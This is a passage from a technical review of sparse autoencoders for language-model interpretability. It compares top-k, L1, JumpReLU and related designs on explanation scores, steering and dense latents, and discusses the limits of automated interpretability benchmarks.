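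Karvonen and colleagues plot the explanation scores for each design but do not say whether L1, top-k or batch top-k did best. L1 autoencoders did worse than the other designs on five of the eight measures, namely reconstruction and four of the concept tests. They did best on one concept test at an L0 above 200, and about as well as the others on another. Karvonen and colleagues do not report that L1 did worse on the eighth measure, the explanation score, and they note that such scores often do not clearly distinguish between architectures. In an online summary from March 2025, they add that top-k, batch top-k, Gated, JumpReLU and p-anneal autoencoders are often hard to tell apart on the benchmark as a whole.

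The score is sensitive enough to clearly separate autoencoder latents from the language model's own neurons. It also generally rises with width and tends to be higher at low L0, whichever method produced the latents. If hard selection made latents much easier to describe, a benchmark of this size should have shown it, though a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

An earlier release of SAEBench, from December 2024, seemed more favourable to top-k, because top-k autoencoders reached a given explanation score with fewer training tokens than L1 autoencoders. But the L1 autoencoders in that release had many dead latents, and Karvonen and colleagues later retrained them with a better recipe from Anthropic. After retraining, the L1 autoencoders went from relatively little absorption to the most. The 2024 results in general may therefore reflect poor training of the L1 baseline more than the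 effect of the L1 penalty.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of batch top-k autoencoders at or near their random starting values and found that some of these autoencoders had explanation scores close to those of fully trained ones. If training those parts can make so little difference to the score, the choice between two sparsity methods is unlikely to have a large effect, which is another reason not to read much into small gaps between them.

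### Tests that ask the judge to choose

A vague description can still score well if the alternatives are random text. In August 2024, Anthropic introduced two tests that have harder alternatives and don't need a written description. In both, Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model, uses a latent's activating examples to choose between two options, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The contrastive test starts from a list of about a hundred concepts, ranging from photosynthesis to planned obsolescence. For each concept, a language model writes two sentences that are as similar as possible, except that only one involves the concept. The test uses latents that fire on only one of the two sentences, and the judge has to predict which one. Anthropic had often seen latents that seemed to represent flowers but fired on a description of one kind of flower and not another. The judge would probably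 get such a latent wrong, because the latent's examples suggest that it should fire on both descriptions.

In the sort test, the judge sees the strongest examples of two latents and one further example, and decides which latent is more likely to fire on it. This is harder when a latent responds to several unrelated things, because its strongest examples may not resemble the new one. The test can also use two closely related latents to check whether the judge can tell their meanings apart, but the comparison of designs used random pairs.

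Anthropic applied these tests to six sparse autoencoder variants, mostly based on recent outside proposals for reducing shrinkage. It kept its own training settings and added only the main change from each proposal. It varied the sparsity setting at a fixed width and number of training tokens, and plotted the test scores against reconstruction error. At a given error, the newer variants did better than the standard L1 autoencoder. They performed similarly, and Anthropic advises against interpreting the small differences between them.

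Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from this. First, Anthropic had many candidate measures and kept those that improved when an L1 autoencoder's training loss improved, assuming that lower loss means better latents. These measures may favour designs that reconstruct well, which is the main strength of top-k. Second, L1 autoencoders need more active latents (a higher L0) to reach the same reconstruction error, which could lower their scores even if the method had no other effect on the latents.

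The tanh penalty also did much better this time. Anthropic no longer found the uninterpretable latents that had led it to abandon the method in February, and its best guess was that general improvements in training had removed them. Researchers can easily attribute a problem to a sparsity method when something else in the training causes it.

### A score without a judge

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) doesn't use language models as judges, because their answers can vary with the prompt and between runs. GPT-4.1 wrote the benchmark's 5,000 pairs of stories, which cover 1,000 subjects. In each pair, one story describes an extreme form of the subject and the other describes its opposite, such as a hugely powerful computer and a device that cannot add two numbers.

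For each pair, Gulko and colleagues average the activation of every latent over the tokens of each story, which gives two vectors, V₁ and V₂. They then compute

$$C = \max |V_1 - V_2|, \qquad I = \max |V_1 + V_2 - \bar{V}|$$

where V̄ is the average of V₁ + V₂ over all pairs, and each maximum is taken over the latents. C is large if some latent responds very differently to the two stories. I is large if some latent responds to this subject much more, or much less, than it usually does. The final score is C + I − 0.25S, where S is a sparsity term that appears to grow with the number of active latents.

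They scored 36 autoencoders of six designs from the SAEBench collection, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents. Top-k and p-anneal had the highest scores. The ranking does not separate designs that use hard selection from those that use a penalty, since p-anneal uses a penalty and no hard selection, while batch top-k uses hard selection and was not among the highest-scoring designs.

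The score also may not reflect the typical latent, because it takes a maximum, so a single latent out of 65,000 determines C for each pair. Gulko and colleagues say they rescale the differences before taking the maximum, using a method that normally makes the smallest value 0 and the largest 1. If they did this separately for each pair, the maximum would always be 1, but their worked example for the computer stories gives a C of 109.3. Raw activation strength may therefore still affect the result. Shrinkage would then lower the scores of L1 autoencoders even if their latents were just as interpretable.

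*CE-Bench* also does not provide independent support for SAEBench. Gulko and colleagues chose the sparsity term's weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement with SAEBench's explanation scores on 48 autoencoders, including the 36 in this comparison. With that weight, the two benchmarks put 77% of pairs of autoencoders in the same order, compared with 70% without the sparsity term. The improvement suggests that SAEBench's explanation scores depend partly on L0, which makes matching L0 even more important when comparing designs.

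### Does the advantage survive a fair match?

The table lists what each comparison held fixed and what it found.

| Comparison | Design | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Text patterns, GPT-2 small | Width; L0 approximately | Top-k recall over 1.5 times the L1 value, precision over 0.9 times |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | 100 latents rated blind, weakest activations hidden | No explicit match | No discernible difference |
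| Anthropic, June 2024 | Simulated activations, 200–250 latents per run | Neither L0 nor reconstruction | Top-k level with an L1 run that had lower L0 and worse reconstruction |
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Sort and contrastive tests | Width, training tokens, reconstruction | Newer variants ahead of L1 but level with each other |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024 | 405 human ratings; simulated activations for 154 autoencoders | Width; L0 approximately, in the human ratings only | Top-k, Gated and JumpReLU similar; no L1 baseline |
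| Karvonen and colleagues, 2025 | Predictions from descriptions, 1,000 latents per autoencoder | Width and training data; L0 approximately | No stated lead for top-k or batch top-k over L1 |
| Gulko and colleagues, 2025 | Contrasting stories, 36 autoencoders | Width | Top-k and p-anneal highest, on a score that penalises active latents |

Differences in width can't explain the advantage where it appears, because Gao and colleagues and the August study both used the same width for all designs. Dead latents complicate this, because an L1 autoencoder with many of them is in effect narrower, and narrower autoencoders tend to score lower.

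With L0 held fixed, top-k latents are clearly easier to explain with text patterns, but SAEBench's descriptions do not seem to show a difference between the methods. Both results could be right, because the two tests measure different things. Top-k latents might follow particular words and phrases more closely, which would make them easier to explain with short patterns. A language model can also describe broad themes, so it would explain the other latents just as easily.

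At the same reconstruction error, top-k latents get higher explanation scores than L1 latents, but lower L0 may be the whole reason. Suppose the explanation score depended only on L0, and was 0.86 with 40 active latents and 0.82 with 80. If a top-k autoencoder needed 40 active latents to reach a certain reconstruction error and an L1 autoencoder needed 80, top-k would lead by 0.04 at that error, even though the two would score equally at the same L0. This would explain both the August result and the lack of a clear gap in SAEBench, but not the higher recall that Gao and colleagues found at similar L0.

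Researchers normally can't match width, L0 and reconstruction error all at once, because a well-trained top-k autoencoder reconstructs better than an L1 autoencoder with the same width and L0. Stopping the top-k training early could make the errors equal, but it would also change the latents. The choice of comparison therefore depends on the question. Someone who needs a certain level of reconstruction has good reason to prefer top-k, because it reaches that level with fewer active latents, and those latents tend to be easier to explain. Testing whether hard selection itself produces cleaner latents requires comparing autoencoders with the same L0.

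An explanation score covers only the latents and ignores whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so two methods can have equal scores without being equally good. If top-k latents are as easy to explain as L1 latents and also capture more of the activations, a reader learns more about the network from them.

Nobody appears to have repeated the language-model comparisons in 2026 with new explanation scores and an L1 baseline. The closest replication is Bal's toy network, where the true features are known, so no judge is needed. With L0 matched at about four active latents, every top-k run learned a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 to each of the 22 features. The L1 runs did so for 77% of the features on average. An explanation score might not have reflected this difference, and both methods did much worse with more active latents.

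*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) approaches the question from the other side and adds a penalty to top-k autoencoders. The experiments use image embeddings from three vision models, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + \lambda R$$

where R is the new sparsity penalty and λ = 0 gives the ordinary top-k autoencoder. One version of R is an L1 penalty on the latents that top-k did not select. The paper compares autoencoders that differ only in this penalty, and reports more coherent latents with it than without it. If the result extends to language models, limiting the number of active latents is not enough to make them as interpretable as they could be, and a penalty of the L1 type can still help after hard selection has fixed L0.

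## Can an explanation score show that a latent stands for one feature?

An explanation score measures how well a description predicts when a latent fires. It does not test whether the described property is elementary, or whether the decoder direction matches it. Top-k and L1 latents mostly get similar scores, but this is little help in judging which method yields more single-feature latents unless a high score is evidence of a single feature.

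### Composed and mixed latents with perfect scores

In the earlier example with colours and shapes, the composed latent fires only for red squares. Given the description "red squares", a judge can predict every firing, so the latent gets 14 out of 14 in a test like SAEBench's. Asking the judge to predict strength as well doesn't lower the score, because the latent's activation is 1.41 for every red square. The "red" latent, described as "red things", gets the same scores.

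The mixed latent can also get a perfect score. It fires on everything red or square, and "red or square things" describes this exactly. If the test also scores how strongly the latent fires, the description must add that it fires twice as strongly on things that are both. Language models do write two-part descriptions like this. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives one, for a latent in the language model Pythia-6.9B, that covers both the word "security" and "oz", the abbreviation for ounces.

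A latent that blends many unrelated features would be hard to describe briefly, so it would probably get a low explanation score. The score is therefore better for detecting such latents than for detecting conjunctions or blends of two features.

### A good description of a latent with the wrong direction

The judge is given information about when a latent fires but not about its decoder direction, so a latent can score well even if that direction stays close to a random one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested batch top-k autoencoders with about 74,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. GPT-4o mini described 200 latents from each autoencoder and predicted which of 100 sequences activated each one. Half of the sequences did, so guessing would score 0.5. The constrained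 latents scored 0.88 on average, and the ordinary ones 0.90.

According to the paper, the chance that any latent could match a given feature's direction under this constraint is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. But the constraint leaves more room than that figure suggests. A random starting direction r is almost at right angles to any feature direction f, so a latent can still learn

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This direction satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the constrained latents could learn a good deal about real features. But 64% of the squared length of d is random, and the explanation score barely reflects this.

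Freezing the encoder directions at random values had a much larger effect, and only about 30% of those latents scored above 0.7. The score depends on what a latent fires on, but it can't show that the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction represents the same property.

Gao and colleagues tried a measure that also involves the decoder. They used their text patterns to predict each latent's activation, decoded the predicted values, and checked how well GPT-2 predicted text using the result. Wider and sparser autoencoders did better. This measure penalises latents that are easy to explain but reconstruct the activations badly. It would still miss composed latents, which can be easy to explain and reconstruct well.

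### How the choice of examples changes the score

An explanation's score depends on which inactive examples the judge sees. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent for "don't stop" that is described as "the word stop". If the judge sees four activating sequences and ten random ones, it will probably classify all 14 correctly, because random text seldom contains "stop". If the ten inactive sequences were about bus stops and stop signs, the judge would get only the four activating sequences right and score 0.29. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to become more severe as autoencoders grow and their latents become more specific.

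Random controls can also hide a composed latent. Suppose a latent fires only for red squares, but its description is "red things". Few random sequences mention anything red, so the wrong description scores well and the latent appears to stand for red alone. The test would expose the error only if its inactive examples included other red things, such as red balls.

The choice of activating examples matters just as much. Suppose a latent activates at about 10 on 100 passages about computer security and at about 1 on 900 unrelated passages. A language model shown mainly the strongest examples will describe the latent as "computer security". The table gives approximate scores for this description before and after removing all activations below 2, assuming the judge applies the description without error.

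| Test | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest firings and random text | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correlation with activation strength | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| SAEBench's mix of 14 sequences | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 50 firings drawn evenly and 50 inactive passages | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Before the cutoff, nine in ten firings are unrelated to computer security, yet three of the four tests give scores above 0.9. The unrelated passages have almost the same total strength as the security ones, so on average one of the two sequences that SAEBench samples by strength is unrelated, and the judge gets it wrong. In the even sample, about 45 of the 50 firings are unrelated, and the judge gets all of them wrong.

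Scoring only whether a latent fires gives a weak activation the same weight as a strong one. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* reports that SAEBench has a small safeguard against this: it counts a sequence as active only if the activation exceeds 1% of the latent's maximum. The weak activations in the example are about 10% of the maximum, so they still count.

The cutoff raises the last score from 0.55 to 1.00 without changing the latent's direction. A higher score for top-k on evenly drawn firings could therefore be due only to the scarcity of weak activations that Anthropic noticed in its top-k latents. This affects correlation scores less, because weak activations contribute little to them.

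### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether explanation scores depend on the studied network having learned anything. They trained top-k autoencoders with k = 32 on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of randomised network. The first kept the original embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and replaced all other weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The second replaced the embeddings too, and the third used the model's weights from before training. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different input vector every time.

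Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents from each autoencoder. Then, given passages with certain tokens marked, it judged whether the latent fired on those tokens. On the largest model, the score curves for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Among the smallest models, the randomised networks scored relatively low. This fits an earlier result from Anthropic, in which scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

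Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score alone does not show that an autoencoder has recovered something the network learned. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers may preserve or even strengthen. In toy experiments, they found some support for both possibilities but could not determine which one explains the transformer results.

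The latents from random networks are also simpler. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest activations spread over different tokens. In randomised networks, latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens, and those that fired on more varied tokens usually had worse scores. Only the trained network had latents that fired on varied tokens and still scored well. One latent from an untrained network fires on "trainers", whether the word refers to people at a tennis club, devices for medical practice or running shoes. This latent is easy to describe even though the word's three meanings have little in common.

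A commenter in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* makes a similar point, accepting the results as valid but attributing them partly to the scoring procedure. The commenter cites replies from Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, two SAEBench researchers, and also notes that the sampled latents from random networks all fire on single tokens.

Even a random network carries information about which token it has received, so a latent for "trainers" may correctly represent a single feature of that network. The experiment therefore does not show that such latents are mixed. But the average score doesn't distinguish them from latents for more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues did not train L1 autoencoders on the transformers, so their control can't show whether one method is more prone to this problem.

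Heap and colleagues also got similar explanation scores from an autoencoder that reconstructed the activations far less well than their usual design. They trained it on Pythia-1B with k = 4 and only twice as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions, while their usual design has 64 times as many latents as dimensions.

### Does the latent fire on new text?

Most explanation scores use text on which researchers already know the latent's activations. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) instead tests latents on new text. Given examples that activate a latent, a language model writes ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

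Some latents look interpretable in their strongest examples but have only moderate or low sensitivity, meaning they fail to fire on some of the text where they should. Anthropic had noticed similar failures in its flower latents. An ordinary explanation score can miss these failures if its inactive examples are random text, because random text rarely contains cases where the latent should have fired.

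The language model writes the new texts from activating examples alone. In preliminary tests, adding the latent's description made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. Overly broad descriptions would have this effect. For example, a model given only the description "the word stop" might write a sentence about a bus stop, while a model given the examples would probably write something closer to "don't stop".

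The measure depends on whether the new texts share the property that activates the latent, which the researchers checked with human raters. If they do, low sensitivity means the latent is an unreliable detector, and its failure to activate is weak evidence that the property is absent. A similar problem appeared in the paraphrase tests on top-k latents in GPT-2, where rare latents often stopped activating when the text was reworded.

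High sensitivity does not rule out a composed latent. The examples for a "red and square" latent all describe red squares, so the new texts will too, and the latent will fire on all of them.

### Do better-explained latents steer better?

Steering tests a latent's decoder direction, which explanation scores leave out. A researcher adds a multiple of this direction to the network's activations during text generation and checks whether the described concept appears in the text. If the description is "computer security" but the direction also represents something else, that may appear in the text too.

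*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares the two measures across 90 autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each. The autoencoders cover three language models, five designs and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. The researchers used 100 latents from each autoencoder to steer the model's responses to ten instructions. They chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

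The study reports Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of autoencoders. Without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Across all 90 autoencoders, τ was 0.30, so the autoencoder with the higher explanation score also had the higher steering score in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

The table shows this for each design. The last column compares explanation scores with the percentage improvement in steering after the researchers kept only the most effective latents. They selected these by amplifying one latent at a time and measuring how much the language model's confidence in its next token changed.

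| Design | τ with steering score | τ with improvement after selection |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| Top-k | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| L1 | 0.36 | −0.28 |
| Batch top-k | 0.32 | −0.23 |
| Gated | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| All designs | 0.30 | −0.07 |

With only 18 autoencoders per design, values between about −0.35 and 0.35 can easily arise by chance. The study therefore gives no reason to think that explanation scores predict steering better for top-k than for L1.

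L0 may account for part of the overall relation between explanation scores and steering. Among autoencoders with an L0 of about 50, τ was 0.54. It fell to 0.35 at 80 and 0.18 at both 160 and 320, and was slightly negative at the two highest L0 levels. So when researchers compare designs at the same L0, explanation scores are a useful guide to steering only if the autoencoders are fairly sparse.

The paper interprets the last column as evidence that the relation disappears among the latents that steer best, but the column measures improvement over each autoencoder's own starting score. An autoencoder that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the correlation could be zero even if better-explained latents still steered better after selection.

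The study also compares averages for whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether the best-explained latents within one autoencoder steer better than the others. Before selection, the average steering scores for the three language models were only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2. Most latents steered poorly, whatever their explanation scores. A latent that steers poorly may still stand for one feature, because it can correctly detect a property of the input that has little influence on what the model writes next.

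### What a high score establishes

A high score shows that a short description predicts when the latent fires on text like the test examples. The score reflects a real property of the encoder, since latents with random encoder directions usually score much lower and latents from the noise control score near chance. A high score may be enough for someone who wants to use a latent to find passages about computer security, provided the test includes weak firings and passages on related subjects.

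A low score is harder to interpret, because the language model may have missed a simple pattern. One latent in Heap and colleagues' randomised networks fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as firing on people or entities that have authority over something. A judge using that description would do badly, although "the word Stark" fits all three examples.

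## Why do top-k autoencoders have more very frequent latents, and do these mean anything?

Top-k autoencoders tend to have more dense latents, which fire very frequently, than autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty. A few dense latents hardly affect an average explanation score, because it counts every latent once however often it fires, yet they turn up in almost any sentence a researcher looks at. Many dense latents seem to follow real directions in the network's activations, but researchers have explained fewer than half of the ones they studied most closely. A latent that follows a real direction may still blend several features.

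### How many latents fire very often

Let p_i be the share of tokens on which latent i fires. Adding these shares over all M latents gives L0:

$$L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

The average latent therefore fires on a fraction L0/M of tokens. With 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50, this is about 0.04%, so a latent that fires on 1% of tokens does so about 26 times as often as the average latent.

In its June 2024 comparison, Anthropic counted the latents above two thresholds.

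| Autoencoder | L0 | Latents firing on over 1% of tokens | Latents firing on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Differences in L0 do not explain these counts. The top-k run with k = 20 had about half as many active latents per token as the L1 run, but four times as many latents that fired on over 1% of tokens. Anthropic writes that both top-k and Gated autoencoders have more dense latents than L1 ones. The Gated run had more than the L1 run only at the lower threshold, and had fewer above 1%. Each row is a single run, so the difference between 8 and 13 means little, but the difference between 261 and 13 is too large to dismiss.

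A latent that fires on 1% of tokens can be ordinary, because common words and punctuation marks are more frequent than that. Latents that fire on over 10% of tokens are harder to explain. In a run with k = 100, Anthropic found dozens of them, and they seemed largely uninterpretable. Some runs with higher k had several latents that fired on 20% to 50% of tokens for no clear reason. Anthropic also inspected the most frequent latents in a run with k = 20 and about 256,000 latents, and concluded that dense latents did not seem pathological at that sparsity. It advised training sparser autoencoders.

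Rajamanoharan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their Gemma 2 9B autoencoders. They compared autoencoders that worsened the language model's predictions equally when their reconstructions replaced the original activations. Top-k and JumpReLU autoencoders consistently had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated autoencoders, which are trained with an L1 penalty. These latents were less interpretable than others, though the gap was smaller in sparser autoencoders. The difference in counts did not hold for latents that fired on over 1% of tokens, and some Gated autoencoders had considerably more of these than JumpReLU ones.

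Even in the least sparse autoencoders, fewer than 0.06% of the roughly 131,000 latents, or at most 78, fired on more than 10% of tokens. But 78 such latents would account for at least 7.8 of the fewer than 100 latents active on an average token (L0). A random sample of 1,000 latents would usually include at most one of these very frequent latents, so we can infer almost nothing about them from the similar average scores of top-k and L1 latents.

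### Why an L1 penalty discourages frequent latents

With the same orthonormal dictionary and the same L0, L1 and batch top-k would produce the same firing frequencies. The extra dense latents in top-k autoencoders therefore probably come from differences in what the two methods learn.

The L1 penalty discourages dense latents. A latent that fires on a share p_i of tokens, with an average strength of s_i when active, adds λp_i s_i to the average loss. If it fires on half of all tokens at an average strength of 3, it adds 1.5λ per token. A top-k autoencoder has no such penalty. The only drawback of a dense latent there is that it takes one of the k places when it fires, displacing whatever the strongest rejected latent would have contributed.

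As k grows, the strongest rejected latent gets weaker, so a latent needs a lower score to be kept. In the orthonormal case, keeping a latent with score a reduces the squared error by a². If the strongest rejected latent has a score of 2, a direction present at 1.5 on most tokens is not worth including. With a larger k, the strongest rejected score might be 0.5, and the same direction is then worth including on most tokens. This would explain why Anthropic saw more dense latents at higher k.

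An L1 penalty can also blend a frequent feature into the latents for rarer ones, for the same reason that it favours a "red and square" latent over two separate ones. Suppose half of all tokens contain a frequent feature at strength 3, and each of these tokens also contains one of many rare features at strength 4, with a direction orthogonal to the first. The penalty on such a token is 7λ with two separate latents, but only 5λ with a single latent along the sum of the two features.

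Top-k autoencoders have a similar incentive only when k is small, because blending features into one latent then frees one of the k active places. An L1 autoencoder may therefore have few very frequent latents because it has spread a frequent feature over many composed latents. Anthropic and Rajamanoharan et al. counted frequent latents but did not check for this, so their counts alone don't show which method has the cleaner dictionary.

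Dense latents can form without hard competition. JumpReLU latents do not compete with each other, and in the Gemma study JumpReLU autoencoders had about as many dense latents as top-k ones, or fewer. Their training penalty is the same for every active latent, however strongly it activates. Anthropic's tanh penalty also led to dense latents. In all three methods, activating a latent more strongly adds little or no penalty.

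Anthropic instead attributes dense latents to methods that reduce shrinkage. The Gated design counts against this explanation because it avoids most shrinkage but had only eight latents above 1% in Anthropic's table. However, it is still trained with an L1 penalty. Training a JumpReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty would be a more direct test. In the online discussion *jumprelu saes early access to gemma 2 saes*, one of the JumpReLU developers guessed that this change would remove the dense latents, but said the team had not checked.

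In research notes from March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a more general reason why limiting L0 does not prevent dense latents. L0 is the sum of all firing frequencies, so a penalty on L0 depends only on their average. Two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens incur the same penalty as one that fires on 19.9% and another that fires on 0.1%. A top-k autoencoder fixes this sum by setting k, but it also doesn't constrain how the sum is divided among latents. If a few dense latents help reconstruction, training can keep them and let other latents fire less often.

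### Frequent latents when k is close to the number of dimensions

An autoencoder with enough active latents can reconstruct well without rare latents. Gao and colleagues trained top-k autoencoders with k = 512 on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions. With 2,048 latents, the average latent must fire on 512/2,048, or 25%, of tokens. The researchers found that solutions with k near the number of dimensions resemble principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

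Latents that fire very often need not match any feature. For example, a top-k autoencoder could assign two latents to each of the 512 leading principal components, one for each direction, because latent activations cannot be negative. At most one latent in each pair would be active on any token, so the autoencoder would stay within its limit of 512 active latents and reproduce everything in those 512 dimensions. The only remaining error would come from the 256 dimensions with the least variance. Each latent would fire on roughly half of all tokens.

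Gao and colleagues note that latents in this regime are easy to explain with text patterns because many of them fire extremely often. If a latent fires on 90% of tokens, a pattern that matches every token has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, but it doesn't show what the latent represents.

Dense latents also appear when k is much smaller. Gao and colleagues repeatedly found the same latents among the densest in different GPT-2 small autoencoders. Some tracked a token's position in the passage, one responded to the first token, and another responded to repetition. Different training setups would be unlikely to produce the same latents by chance, so they probably reflect something in GPT-2. Some of them formed opposed pairs, which Gao and colleagues interpreted as a failure of optimisation.

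### What do dense latents respond to?

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) argues that many dense latents represent properties that the network uses almost everywhere. For example, a language model always has to represent roughly where it is in a sentence to predict when the next full stop is due, so a latent that correctly captures this property would have to fire often.

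The study covered JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. Each autoencoder has about 16,000 latents. The study defined dense latents as those that fire on over 10% of tokens, and used automated tests to sort them into six classes.

| Class | What the latents track | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
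| Context-binding | The idea currently under discussion | Over 75% of steering changes go in the expected direction |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 0.2 of the encoder direction lies along the ten least influential output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 |
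| Principal-component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

AUC measures how well one quantity separates two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Among dense latents, position latents come closest to having the clear meaning researchers hope to find in any latent. Sun and colleagues measured how far the network's activations lay along each dense latent's decoder direction on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, and compared this with the token's position. The latents that tracked paragraphs did not react to artificial line breaks inside a paragraph, so they seem to follow real paragraph boundaries and not just newline characters.

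Nullspace latents show why a latent that looks uninterpretable may still matter. The text they fire on and the tokens they promote give no clear clue to their meaning. In layer 25, they made up only 0.4% of all latents but 40% of the dense ones. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one pair of these latents from the network's activations, the model's predictions became less spread out across possible next tokens. The effect shrank substantially when they froze the scaling step that normalises the activations. The network therefore probably uses this direction to regulate its confidence, which a judge who sees only activating passages could not discover.

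Alphabet latents are easier to describe, but only from their effect on the output. One fires on 15% of tokens, and 97 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with M. Layer 25 had 21 dense alphabet latents, about 20% of its dense latents, which implies roughly 105 dense latents out of 16,384. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found fewer than 79 in dictionaries eight times as wide. The number of dense latents may therefore depend more on the network than on the dictionary's width, although the two studies used different models and layers.

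### Latents whose meaning changes from text to text

Context-binding latents do not fit easily with the idea that each latent represents a single feature. They fire on long stretches of text about one idea, but the idea differs between texts. In one text, a latent in layer 12 fired on facts about casinos while its opposite fired on a search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents fired on healthcare and a press conference.

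To test whether these latents influence the model, Sun and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B continue a text, first normally and then with its activations pushed towards one latent of a pair or the other. A language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the passages on which the first latent had fired or to those on which the second had. For one pair in layer 13, 81.5% of the changes in the judge's answer went in the expected direction.

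The judge needed examples from the same text to interpret the result. For the casino pair, it answered "unclear" in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text and in 71% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the network uses these directions as temporary storage for whatever the current text is about. They cannot rule out that each latent represents one abstract property that people find hard to name. If the directions are temporary storage, no fixed description of such a latent could be correct, even if the latent's direction matched the network's exactly.

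### Do the directions come from the network or from training?

Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the suspected source from the activations. They trained top-k autoencoders on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace spanned by the dense latents, which contains every combination of their directions. They then set the part of the activations in that subspace to zero and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents. They ran the experiment with autoencoders of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

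The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents after the first removal, but still had many after the control. Dense latents therefore seem to depend on particular directions in this network's activations, rather than arising from top-k training on whatever activations it is given. Longer training did not get rid of them, since their number settled within about the first 100,000 steps.

The test does not show that these directions are features. An autoencoder that used its dense latents only to cover the directions of greatest variance, as in the construction with principal components, would also have no reason to form them once those directions were removed. Sun and colleagues checked this possibility in the JumpReLU autoencoders. One pair of dense latents followed the first principal component, but the others did not have a large part of their length in the space spanned by even the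 first five. High variance therefore cannot fully explain dense latents, at least in that design.

The pairs themselves have two possible explanations. For each latent i, Sun and colleagues calculated

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\left[\cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)\right]$$

where e and d are encoder and decoder directions. The score is close to 1 if another latent points the opposite way in both, because multiplying two values near −1 gives a value near 1. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers did not find any. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fired on over 30% of tokens. The same trend appeared in top-k and JumpReLU autoencoders, and in both GPT-2 and Gemma.

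Gao and colleagues interpreted opposed pairs as an optimisation failure, and a pair does use two latents where one might do. An autoencoder could shift its offset to one end of the axis and use a single latent to measure the distance from there. But that latent would fire on almost every token, while each latent in a pair fires on only some. In a top-k autoencoder, neither solution uses more than one of the k active latents per token. Whether or not the pair is an optimisation failure, it captures a real axis. However, a researcher who interprets each latent separately will describe the two ends of one property as two separate features.

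Sun and colleagues warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without lining up with the features in it. Suppose two features at right angles often occur together, both at strength 3. Latents along the features have activations of 3 and 3, while latents turned by 45 degrees have activations of 4.24 and 0. Both pairs reconstruct the token perfectly, so a top-k autoencoder has the same loss with either pair, as long as k leaves room for the extra active latent. An L1 penalty would even be lower for the turned latents on these tokens, at 4.24λ compared with 6λ. It is lower for the correct latents only on tokens that contain one feature without the other, and dense features seldom occur alone.

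The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier version of this work, supports the warning. In its experiments, the dense subspace stayed the same across random starting points, but the individual latents changed. At least some dense latents may therefore be mixed latents inside a real subspace.

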